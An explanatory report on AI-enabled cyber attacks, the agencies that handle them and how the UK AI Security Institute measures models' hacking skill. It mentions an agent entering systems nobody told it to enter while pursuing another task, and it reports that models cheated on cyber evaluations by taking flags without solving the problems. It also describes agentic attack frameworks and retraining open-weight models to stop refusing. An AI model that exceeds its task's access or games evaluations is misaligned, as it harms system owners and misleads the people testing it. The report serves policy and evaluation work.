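# AI-enabled cyber attacks and how governments cooperate against them

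## What is an AI-enabled cyber attack, and who in government deals with it?

An AI-enabled cyber attack is an attempt to enter, spy on or disrupt computer systems, with an artificial intelligence (AI) model doing some of the work a human attacker would otherwise do. By the end of November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous" such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Canada and the European Commission linked attacks on their own systems to AI tools (Help Net Security, 2026, *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency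 seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI is unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA judged that the AI hacking tools it had encountered let attackers try more targets by more paths, without changing their tactics. This section therefore begins with the ordinary intrusion, which people have carried out for decades.

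### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a chain of stages. Attackers return to earlier stages and skip others, but most intrusions pass through the five below.

**Finding targets.** Specialists call this reconnaissance. A human attacker reads an organisation's website, collects the names of its staff, and checks which of its machines can be reached from the internet and what software they run. This is dull, slow work, so attackers have to choose their targets. An AI model can read and sort this information for many organisations at once. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), researchers mainly at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that even well-resourced groups can manage only so many intrusions at a time, whereas AI systems could pursue thousands and tailor each one to its target.

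According to NCSC figures in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attackers exploited a public-facing application, exploited a remote-working service, misused a valid account, or sent phishing messages, which trick the recipient into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. People could once spot phishing by its clumsy language, but an AI model can write without those mistakes and keep up a conversation. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) lists impersonating recruiters among the ways Chinese and North Korean hackers have used AI.

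The other common way in is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses the flaw. When the software's maker learns of the flaw, it issues a patch, a corrected version that users must install. Until a patch exists, the flaw is a zero-day, and even a careful organisation may have no defence against it. Once the patch is out, the flaw becomes a known or "n-day" vulnerability, which endangers only the many users who have not yet updated. Finding a flaw and writing the exploit used to take a skilled person days or months. Models can now search code for flaws and draft exploits, and NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, named this as the most significant development to expect. By that date, the time between the disclosure of a flaw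 and its first exploitation had already shrunk to days.

Much of the autumn 2026 activity needed none of this skill. The AI tools mostly tried default or leaked passwords and looked for misconfigured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. There may be exceptions. Greig noted that Amazon had reported Chinese hackers using one such tool, allegedly to discover a zero-day.

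**Gaining privileges.** The first account an attacker captures usually belongs to an ordinary user with limited access, so the attacker next tries to gain an administrator's powers. A human attacker searches the machine for stored passwords, careless settings or another flaw. A model can read the same files faster and try the next option as soon as one fails. Greig reported that Canadian officials described incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to holding privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. That is fast, but there was no comparable figure for human attackers.

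In the stage known as **lateral movement**, attackers spread from one machine to others on the network. Human attackers map the network, reuse captured passwords and try not to set off alarms. This requires keeping track of their position and what they have already tried, which early AI models did badly. In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast that over the next two years AI would help skilled attackers minimally at this stage and novices not at all. DiMolfetta reported that Google's November 2026 findings include hackers who used AI to spread through networks.

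**Taking or damaging data.** Spies copy data out, while ransomware gangs encrypt it and demand payment. Someone who has stolen many files still has to find the few that matter, and a model's ordinary office skills are enough for that. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists picking sensitive documents out of large data stores among the misuses already observed. An AI system inside the network could also sort the files there and send out only the valuable ones, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect would make the theft harder to detect.

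AI help matters more at some stages of an attack than at others. The Google DeepMind researchers asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each phase in past attacks to find the bottlenecks. Lowering the cost of a step that is already cheap changes little. But a model that removes the need for a rare specialist may let people complete attacks they could never have finished before.

### Agents, safeguards and open-weight models

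A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, that carries out a task over many steps by itself. The model proposes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the shift from passive tools that support human decisions to systems that act as one of the features that distinguish the present moment.

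The tools in the news in late 2026 are agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets an AI model use ordinary hacking tools across several stages of an attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* summarises an NCSC account in which the model plans steps, examines the results and adapts its next attempt. Most of these frameworks began as legitimate products for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays someone to attack its systems and report the holes. The best known, Artex, is open-source, so anyone can obtain it. The FBI has warned that it lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. The frameworks also create a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, and the NCSC considers them easy to detect for now.

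Developers of AI models try to prevent such use by training the models to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for abuse. Filters and monitoring work only while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that make up the trained model), run it in private and retrain it to stop refusing. Martin reported that the NCSC attributed the low cost of the autumn's attacks largely to the wide availability of frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to models that companies host.

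### Three levels of AI involvement

On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was "AI-enabled". The term covers both attacks in which AI assists human hackers and attacks that an AI agent carries out, which are very different events. Burnham did not say which kind this was (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

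At the lowest level, a person asks a model for help, such as drafting a phishing message or explaining an error, then decides what to do with the answer and types the commands. The attack still moves at human speed, and someone who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one will get stuck.

One level up, a person picks the target and the goal, and an agent takes most of the steps in between. The agentic offensive frameworks are at this level because they need little human input after the initial objectives are set. Another example is a September 2025 campaign against about thirty organisations, which the AI company Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that agents did 80 to 90% of the work.

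An agent can also enter a system that nobody told it to enter, perhaps because doing so helps with some other task, so an attack can happen without a human attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned expert review, notes that when agents fail they can cause harm directly, with no opportunity for a human to step in.

These levels are different from degrees of autonomy, for which researchers have built several scales. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars into six, from Level 0, where a person works without tools, to Level 5, where AI handles every security task in all conditions. In mid-2025 it placed most real systems in the middle of that scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts independently of its user. Such scales measure how much of the work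 a person does, not who chose the goal, and an agent may carry out nearly every step of an attack that a person ordered. The difference matters to the police because they can look for the person who directed the agent.

In May 2025 the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end *advanced* attacks unlikely before 2027, and thought skilled people would still have to be involved. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted by TechInformed, still stated that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported". By November Google was describing a framework adept at getting from a target's internet address to the attacker's objective. This suggests the earlier assessments may be out of date, but it does not quite refute the NCSC's forecast, because attacks that rely on leaked passwords and misconfigured systems are hardly advanced.

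### Capability, uplift and harm

Public argument about AI and hacking runs together three claims that need different evidence.

A claim about capability describes what a model can do under stated conditions, and a test can support it. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that AISI stressed this showed success only against small, weakly defended networks. The National Academies found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI-enabled cyber capabilities.

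Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the tools already available, so it depends on the attacker. The NCSC's January 2024 forecast estimated it separately for each type of attacker. In phishing and other social engineering, the NCSC expected "significant uplift" for novices, who started from a low base, and a smaller gain for highly capable states, which were already good at it.

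Uplift does not require any new skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker breaks into one in every hundred organisations tried. An attacker who tries 50 a month by hand can expect one break-in every two months. An agent that tries 5,000 a month at the same success rate yields 50 break-ins a month. The NCSC could therefore write in November 2026 that the tools behind recent attacks "provide no new capability" to a typical attacker and, in the same post, that they contribute to "an uplift in capability". NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published about a week later in December, is about the progress of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its title does not contradict the November post, which was about the tools attackers already had.

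Harm means an actual loss, such as stolen records or a service that stops working. To attribute harm to AI, an investigator has to show that AI was used and that the attack would have failed or done less damage without it. That evidence is scarce. In the DWP case, ministers inferred the use of AI from the speed and nature of the activity, and IBTimes UK rightly warned against treating this as a completed forensic finding. According to Greig, incident response firms told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year before. The increase is consistent with AI doing damage, but a count of breaches cannot show how many depended on AI.

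### Who in government deals with it

**AI testing institutes** study the models. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. AISI tests leading models before and after their release, passes its findings to the developers so that they can strengthen their safeguards, and works with the NCSC and defence science agencies, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Such an institute can tell ministers what a model can do, but it does not remove intruders from government networks.

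**Cyber defence agencies** do that work, along with the organisations under attack. ITPro reported that in the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant, while its Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises. CISA, which has a similar role in the US, can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, including one on which security updates to install first. For most private companies, its guidance is only advice.

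**Signals intelligence agencies** intercept foreign communications and enter foreign computer systems to gather intelligence. The UK has GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, and the US has the National Security Agency (NSA). Both also protect their own governments' secrets, so they have reasons both to find vulnerabilities and to get them fixed. The NSA developed EternalBlue, an exploit for widely used software, which other attackers used after it leaked. An AI model that is good at finding flaws threatens the secrets these agencies protect, but it could also help their own operations. The agencies also have information that outsiders lack, such as the classified intelligence the NCSC uses in its threat assessments.

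**Law enforcement agencies** look for the people responsible. The FBI investigates cyber attacks in the US, and the National Crime Agency leads the UK's effort against serious cyber crime. They can arrest suspects and seize attackers' servers if a court or a cooperative foreign police force can reach them. State-sponsored hackers are usually out of reach, so the FBI also publishes warnings to potential victims, as it did about Artex on 13 November 2026.

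## Why are intelligence and security agencies involved in testing AI models?

In Britain and the United States, civilian institutes run most government tests of AI models, while intelligence and security agencies advise them, lend them staff and use their results. The American agencies gained a larger role in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order makes the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", and invites developers to give the government early access to those models. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so its role in judging commercial products needs some justification.

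### What the agencies bring to a test

A test result is hard to interpret without knowing what attackers find difficult. If a model can capture an ordinary user's account but fails to move between machines, the importance of that result depends on which of the two tasks holds real attackers back. The NCSC learns this by responding to incidents, and its parent GCHQ by watching foreign hackers. This is probably the best reason for involving them, but it supports a fairly modest role. Companies also know a lot about attackers, and Anthropic disclosed the September 2025 campaign against about thirty organisations. An agency can also share what it knows about attackers without running the test or deciding what follows from it.

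The agencies also have staff with security clearances, and buildings and computers approved for secret material. Some tests need these, for instance a test on a copy of a military network, or one built around a foreign state's technique when that state does not know anyone has noticed it. A secret test is also less likely to end up in a model's training data, which would inflate the model's later scores. But a great deal of testing needs no secrecy of this kind. The US testing body, CAISI, has a mandate to lead *unclassified* evaluations, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.)

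Testing also gives agencies time to prepare before attackers get hold of a model. A model that finds flaws in widely used software endangers everyone who runs that software once attackers have it. With advance warning, CISA can direct civilian agencies to install particular patches. The June order also tells the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and confirm software flaws and decide which patches should go out first. Selected "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, are to receive the models early so that they can strengthen their defences.

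The value of early access depends on how much warning it gives. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allowed 30. Those 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the other trusted partners, so the public release may be later still. That is enough time to fix some flaws, but probably not to update every old machine in a hospital. American agencies cannot count on any warning about a foreign open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

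Finally, the agencies are themselves targets. US law has a category of "national security systems", which the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarises as government systems used for intelligence, codes and ciphers, military command or weapons. The June order gave the officials responsible for these systems 30 days to prioritise defending them. Those officials need to know what the next model can do, but so do many others, including the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that the order also mentions. Being a target justifies showing an agency the test results, but is a poor reason to let it decide what counts as a pass.

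### The British institute

GCHQ was involved in the British effort from early on. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce. By September its advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser, alongside AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

On 1 and 2 November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the codebreakers of GCHQ's predecessor worked during the Second World War. At the summit, he launched the taskforce's permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and several leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no legal power to demand a model or block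 a release, so it depends on the companies' cooperation. Its annual budget is about eight times the $10 million that its American counterpart receives, according to figures in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a new team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study criminal misuse. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. He was partly right, since AISI had tested models for cyber and weapons-related skills from the beginning, but he was also excluding subjects, such as bias, that the word "safety" could have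 covered.

The links with GCHQ have continued. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director. In a rough division of work, AISI measures what a model can do, and the NCSC judges what this means for British organisations and advises them on how to prepare.

### The American institute and its three names

The American body has had a more troubled history. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, created under an executive order by President Joe Biden and housed in NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Security was already one of its main concerns. Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) reported that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, would design and run its tests of advanced models that "pose national security concerns". According to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*, the institute reached agreements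 with OpenAI and Anthropic under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, to test their models before release.

In November 2024 the institute created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a committee of specialists from other parts of government, including the NSA, CISA and the Energy Department's laboratories. The taskforce has no authority over developers. Its members give regular feedback on evaluations, according to NIST, and staff from across government may also take part in the tests.

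On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. He still gave the centre mostly national security work. It was to evaluate the cyber, biological and chemical risks of models, look for hidden "backdoors" in foreign ones, and work with the Defense Department and the intelligence community. It was also to resist what the administration considered burdensome foreign regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that the centre's core function had changed little.

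CAISI's standing peaked on 5 May 2026, when it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the older arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda. By then, every major American developer of frontier models had agreed to some form of government testing.

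Four weeks later the President signed the June order, which gave the central decision to the NSA. The order includes Commerce, CAISI's own department, only among the officials to consult, and BGR notes that the May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation chain. According to unnamed sources in a *Wall Street Journal* report, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. The report adds that the White House also instructed CAISI to take down the 5 May announcement, and that some officials were annoyed because they thought the order had assigned CAISI's existing work to a new group.

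The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI also had no permanent legal basis, so an administration could reshape it at will. A bill to write it into law took only an early step in June, when it passed the House Science Committee (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).

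By autumn 2026 CAISI had a third name, the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", or CAISSI, which AISI used in a post on 12 October. The Associated Press also reports that CAISI was renamed. The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, sets out nearly the same tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", and lists an assessment published under the old name.

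The page doesn't explain the change, but the likely reason is an executive order, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, that directs the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law permits. President Trump announced the order on 29 September, according to Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*. The centre's new name was in use by 12 October, so the centre probably adopted it within two weeks of the announcement. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, but the new name does not mean that the centre now studies only that.

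Who directs the centre matters more than its name. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross, then the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. Cairncross has since left, and Jay Clayton became acting national cyber director in November, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton also oversees the American intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence and chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the group has 120 days to recommend policy on matters including cybersecurity and how AI companies report breaches.

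### A pre-deployment test, step by step

In early September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for federal review. He called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Little else about that review is public, but the May agreements and the June order show how such a test is meant to work.

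The process starts with an agreement, usually a memorandum of understanding that either side can leave. A developer may then ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides this using a classified set of cyber tests, after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and others. The two sides also have to settle how the government will protect the model, since a stolen copy would be valuable to a rival company or a foreign state. The June order lists confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk among the points to cover.

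The developer next gives the testers access to the model, often to a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. The public version refuses many requests for help with hacking, so testing it alone would measure its refusals as much as its skill. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that CAISI uses the altered versions to understand a model's "unmitigated capabilities". The results are close to a worst case, in which someone has stolen the model or found a way around its safeguards. They overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the released product, so testers need to examine the public version too if they want to measure that.

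The tests may involve simulated networks or searches for software flaws, and they can take place in ordinary or classified facilities. CAISI leads the unclassified work, and specialists from other agencies may join in. The White House finished its framework for the June order by the beginning of August but has kept it confidential, so it is unclear how the classified and unclassified testing fit together.

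Afterwards, the testers tell the developer what they found. The company might strengthen its filters, restrict who can use the model, delay the release or do nothing. NIST describes the improvements that follow as "voluntary". The agreements also allow testing after release, which is useful because users get around safeguards in ways that testers missed.

Any publication comes last, and CBS News found that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results, or even say whether a company took part. The halt on CAISI's reports has had exceptions. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that came out after the reported instruction to stop publishing, and a NIST notice shows that the centre, under its new name, has issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. But the assessment covers a Chinese model and the advice is general, so neither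 helps an outsider judge an American model that is about to be released.

### From safety to security

Critics say the focus on security draws attention away from other harms. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, traces this to the American institute's first public workshop in November 2023. The organisers had proposed a working group on "Society and Technology", and Oduro, who works at the research organisation Data & Society, asked for every group to address concerns such as bias and discrimination. Instead, the Society and Technology group became one on "Safety & Security". She also objected that the 2025 mandate made CAISI the main contact point for industry, whereas its predecessor was meant to work with universities and civil society as well. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, made a similar complaint to the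 Associated Press in November 2026, arguing that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Others welcomed the narrower focus. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised CAISI's attention to security flaws and model evaluation, and asked Congress to give the centre enough resources and authority. CAISI cannot study everything on $10 million a year, so it makes sense for it to do the work that requires access to unreleased models and staff with security clearances. Discrimination in hiring or lending usually comes to light after a product is on the market, when other regulators can look for it.

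However, this answer depends on how well those other regulators do the work, and neither government gave the work it was dropping to another body when it renamed its institute. Oduro's own account also suggests that the names mattered less than both sides have assumed, because the American institute had begun to put security first well before Lutnick renamed it.

### Secret standards and voluntary access

 

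The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the June order lets the NSA's director both set the secret standard and decide which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It also points out that the order sets no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although that status gives a company early use of the most capable models.

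Some secrecy is defensible. If the government published its cyber tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and a detailed account of what a model managed to do could help attackers. To allow for this, the Federation proposes that research centres under long-term contract to the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, review the evaluations, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they take no money from the developers. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the reviewers would be more independent of the AI companies than of the agency whose work they were reviewing. They might well catch technical errors, but it is less clear that they would challenge a decision the department had strong reasons to want.

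Access is also voluntary, and the June order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. A company could therefore withhold the model that most needs testing. Supporters reply that the arrangement works, since the major American developers have all signed up. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, supports voluntary testing. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment.

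High participation shows that companies see some benefit in testing, but they have not yet had to choose between a test and a release they badly wanted. They also face some pressure to take part. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement during that dispute. A company in that position may find it unwise to refuse testing.

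### Whether to disclose a vulnerability

The most awkward objection to involving these agencies is that some conduct cyber operations of their own. An agency that finds an unknown flaw can report it to the software's maker, which protects everyone who uses the software, or keep it secret and use it to spy. Keeping it secret can put the public at risk. The NSA's EternalBlue exploit leaked, and the WannaCry outbreak of May 2017, which relied on it, disrupted hospitals across England.

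Governments have procedures for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. In the US this is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that discovers a flaw not yet publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it. The secretariat informs the other agencies, and any that disagree discuss the case. If they cannot settle it, a board decides, by vote if necessary. The board includes the intelligence agencies and departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. Its members weigh the flaw's value for intelligence or police work against how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage it could do. They review any flaw they keep at least once a year. The charter has exceptions, notably for flaws the government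 learned about under agreements with foreign partners or private companies.

GCHQ described the British equivalent in 2018. It presumes that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest, and experts from GCHQ, including the NCSC, consider the arguments for keeping it secret. Difficult cases go to a committee chaired by the NCSC's chief executive, who is responsible for cyber defence but works in the same organisation as the people who want to use the flaw.

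Many AI tests don't raise the problem because they use flaws that the testers planted or that were already public. It arises when a model searches real software for new flaws. Under the June order, the government may have a covered model for up to 30 days before hospitals, banks and other trusted partners receive it. In that time, the NSA could use the model to look for flaws that no one else yet has the means to find. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model, so the terms of access may forbid this, but outsiders can't check because the framework is confidential. The order doesn't mention the equities process, although that process's charter appears to cover a new flaw regardless of how an agency found it.

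There are three reasons to expect the agencies to disclose more software flaws than they once did. The developer has had the model for longer than the government, and can search the same software and report what it finds. Other companies' models will probably find many of the same flaws before long, which makes a secret flaw less useful for spying and more dangerous to leave unfixed. And the Treasury, not the NSA, leads the clearinghouse that is supposed to get flaws fixed, though it must consult the NSA in setting it up. Comparing the number of flaws the government finds through early access with the number it reports to the makers would help show how much the agencies disclose, but the order does not require anyone to keep these counts.

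## How do governments measure whether a model can attack a network?

The NSA classifies its cyber tests, and CAISI has published little about American models since the June order, so most of what outsiders know about how governments measure a model's hacking skill comes from Britain's AISI. AISI gives models short, separate hacking problems and counts how many they solve. From those results it also estimates a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. It also places models in cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where they must carry out an attack in many stages. The short problems are easy to repeat but don't much resemble an intrusion. The ranges are more realistic, but AISI has built only a few and usually gives a model about ten attempts at each.

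### Narrow tasks

Many of the short problems are capture-the-flag challenges, a format hackers have long used in competitions. The testers hide a line of text, called the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model must find and exploit the weakness to read the flag. Software can check the answer, so nobody has to judge how good an attempt was.

AISI's suite has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code), attacks on websites, cryptography, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The tiers are technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. In AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, apprentice tasks correspond to less than a year of experience and expert tasks typically to more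 than ten.

Models solved apprentice tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and about half the time by late 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. Digital Watch gives the average pass rates on the expert tier as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The Mythos Preview figure is 4.4 points lower than the one AISI had published a few weeks before, perhaps because the selection of tasks or runs had changed. That difference is larger than the 2.8-point gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so these results don't reliably show which of the two is better at hacking. The 19-point gap between GPT-5.5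 and GPT-5.4 is much harder to explain by such changes.

A model's pass rate also depends on how long testers let it work. They measure this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and stop a run when it has used up its token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of larger budgets. Its cyber data came from AISI's tests of ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Larger budgets raised the scores substantially. Across the paper's benchmarks, newer models also reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore miss some of the progress between model generations.

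In those tests, the software told the model whether it had completed the task, and the model could keep trying if it hadn't. This feedback is partly realistic, since a real attacker also finds out whether a password works. McFadyen and colleagues argue for reporting results across a range of budgets. Results at the high end indicate what a well-funded group could achieve, and those at the low end indicate what almost anyone could afford to do.

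Models can also get high scores by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating usually means getting the flag without solving the problem, for instance because the testers left a copy where the model could read it. It is harder to define in hacking than in mathematics, because real attackers look for ways in that nobody intended. A shortcut that exists only because the system is a test should not count, but evaluators have to read the record of what the model did to find one. AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps them do this for long runs.

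Even when a model passes an expert task without cheating, it demonstrates only one skill. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI built ranges because narrow tasks lack realism, have limited complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly. Before turning to ranges, AISI took a second measurement from its narrow tasks.

### Time horizons

A pass rate can't rise above 100%, so it is a poor way to follow a trend over several years. The time horizon avoids this limit by measuring skill in hours of human work. AISI estimates how long a cyber expert would need for each narrow task. It timed real experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' guesses for the others, according to its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI then compares each model's success rate with the length of the tasks.

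AISI credits the method to METR, a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for software engineering. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts near certain success on very short tasks and falls towards certain failure on very long ones. It can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here p(t) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes an expert time t. The number h is the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which this probability is one half. The number k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. AISI's May 2026 post gives horizons without an equation, so its fit may differ from METR's in detail.

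The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p(t) is 0.8. At that point (t / h)^k equals one quarter, so t = h / 4^(1/k). If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if k is 0.5, a sixteenth. AISI estimated the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, at 16 minutes. If k were 1, for example, the model's 50% horizon would be 64 minutes, and it would have about a 21% chance of completing a four-hour task. All these times are human working times, and the model may take much more or less.

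Horizons are directly comparable only at the same success rate, and AISI used 50% in its December 2025 report but 80% in its May 2026 post. The choice matters less for measuring how fast horizons grow. If k stays the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double in the same time. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for both.

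To turn a doubling time of d months into a yearly factor, calculate 2^(12/d). The table does this for the estimates in AISI's post.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | about 2.8 times |
| Cyber tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | about 5.9 times |
| The February estimate with one model left out, slowest case | 5.0 months | about 5.3 times |
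| The February estimate with one model left out, fastest case | 4.1 months | about 7.6 times |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | about 7.2 times |

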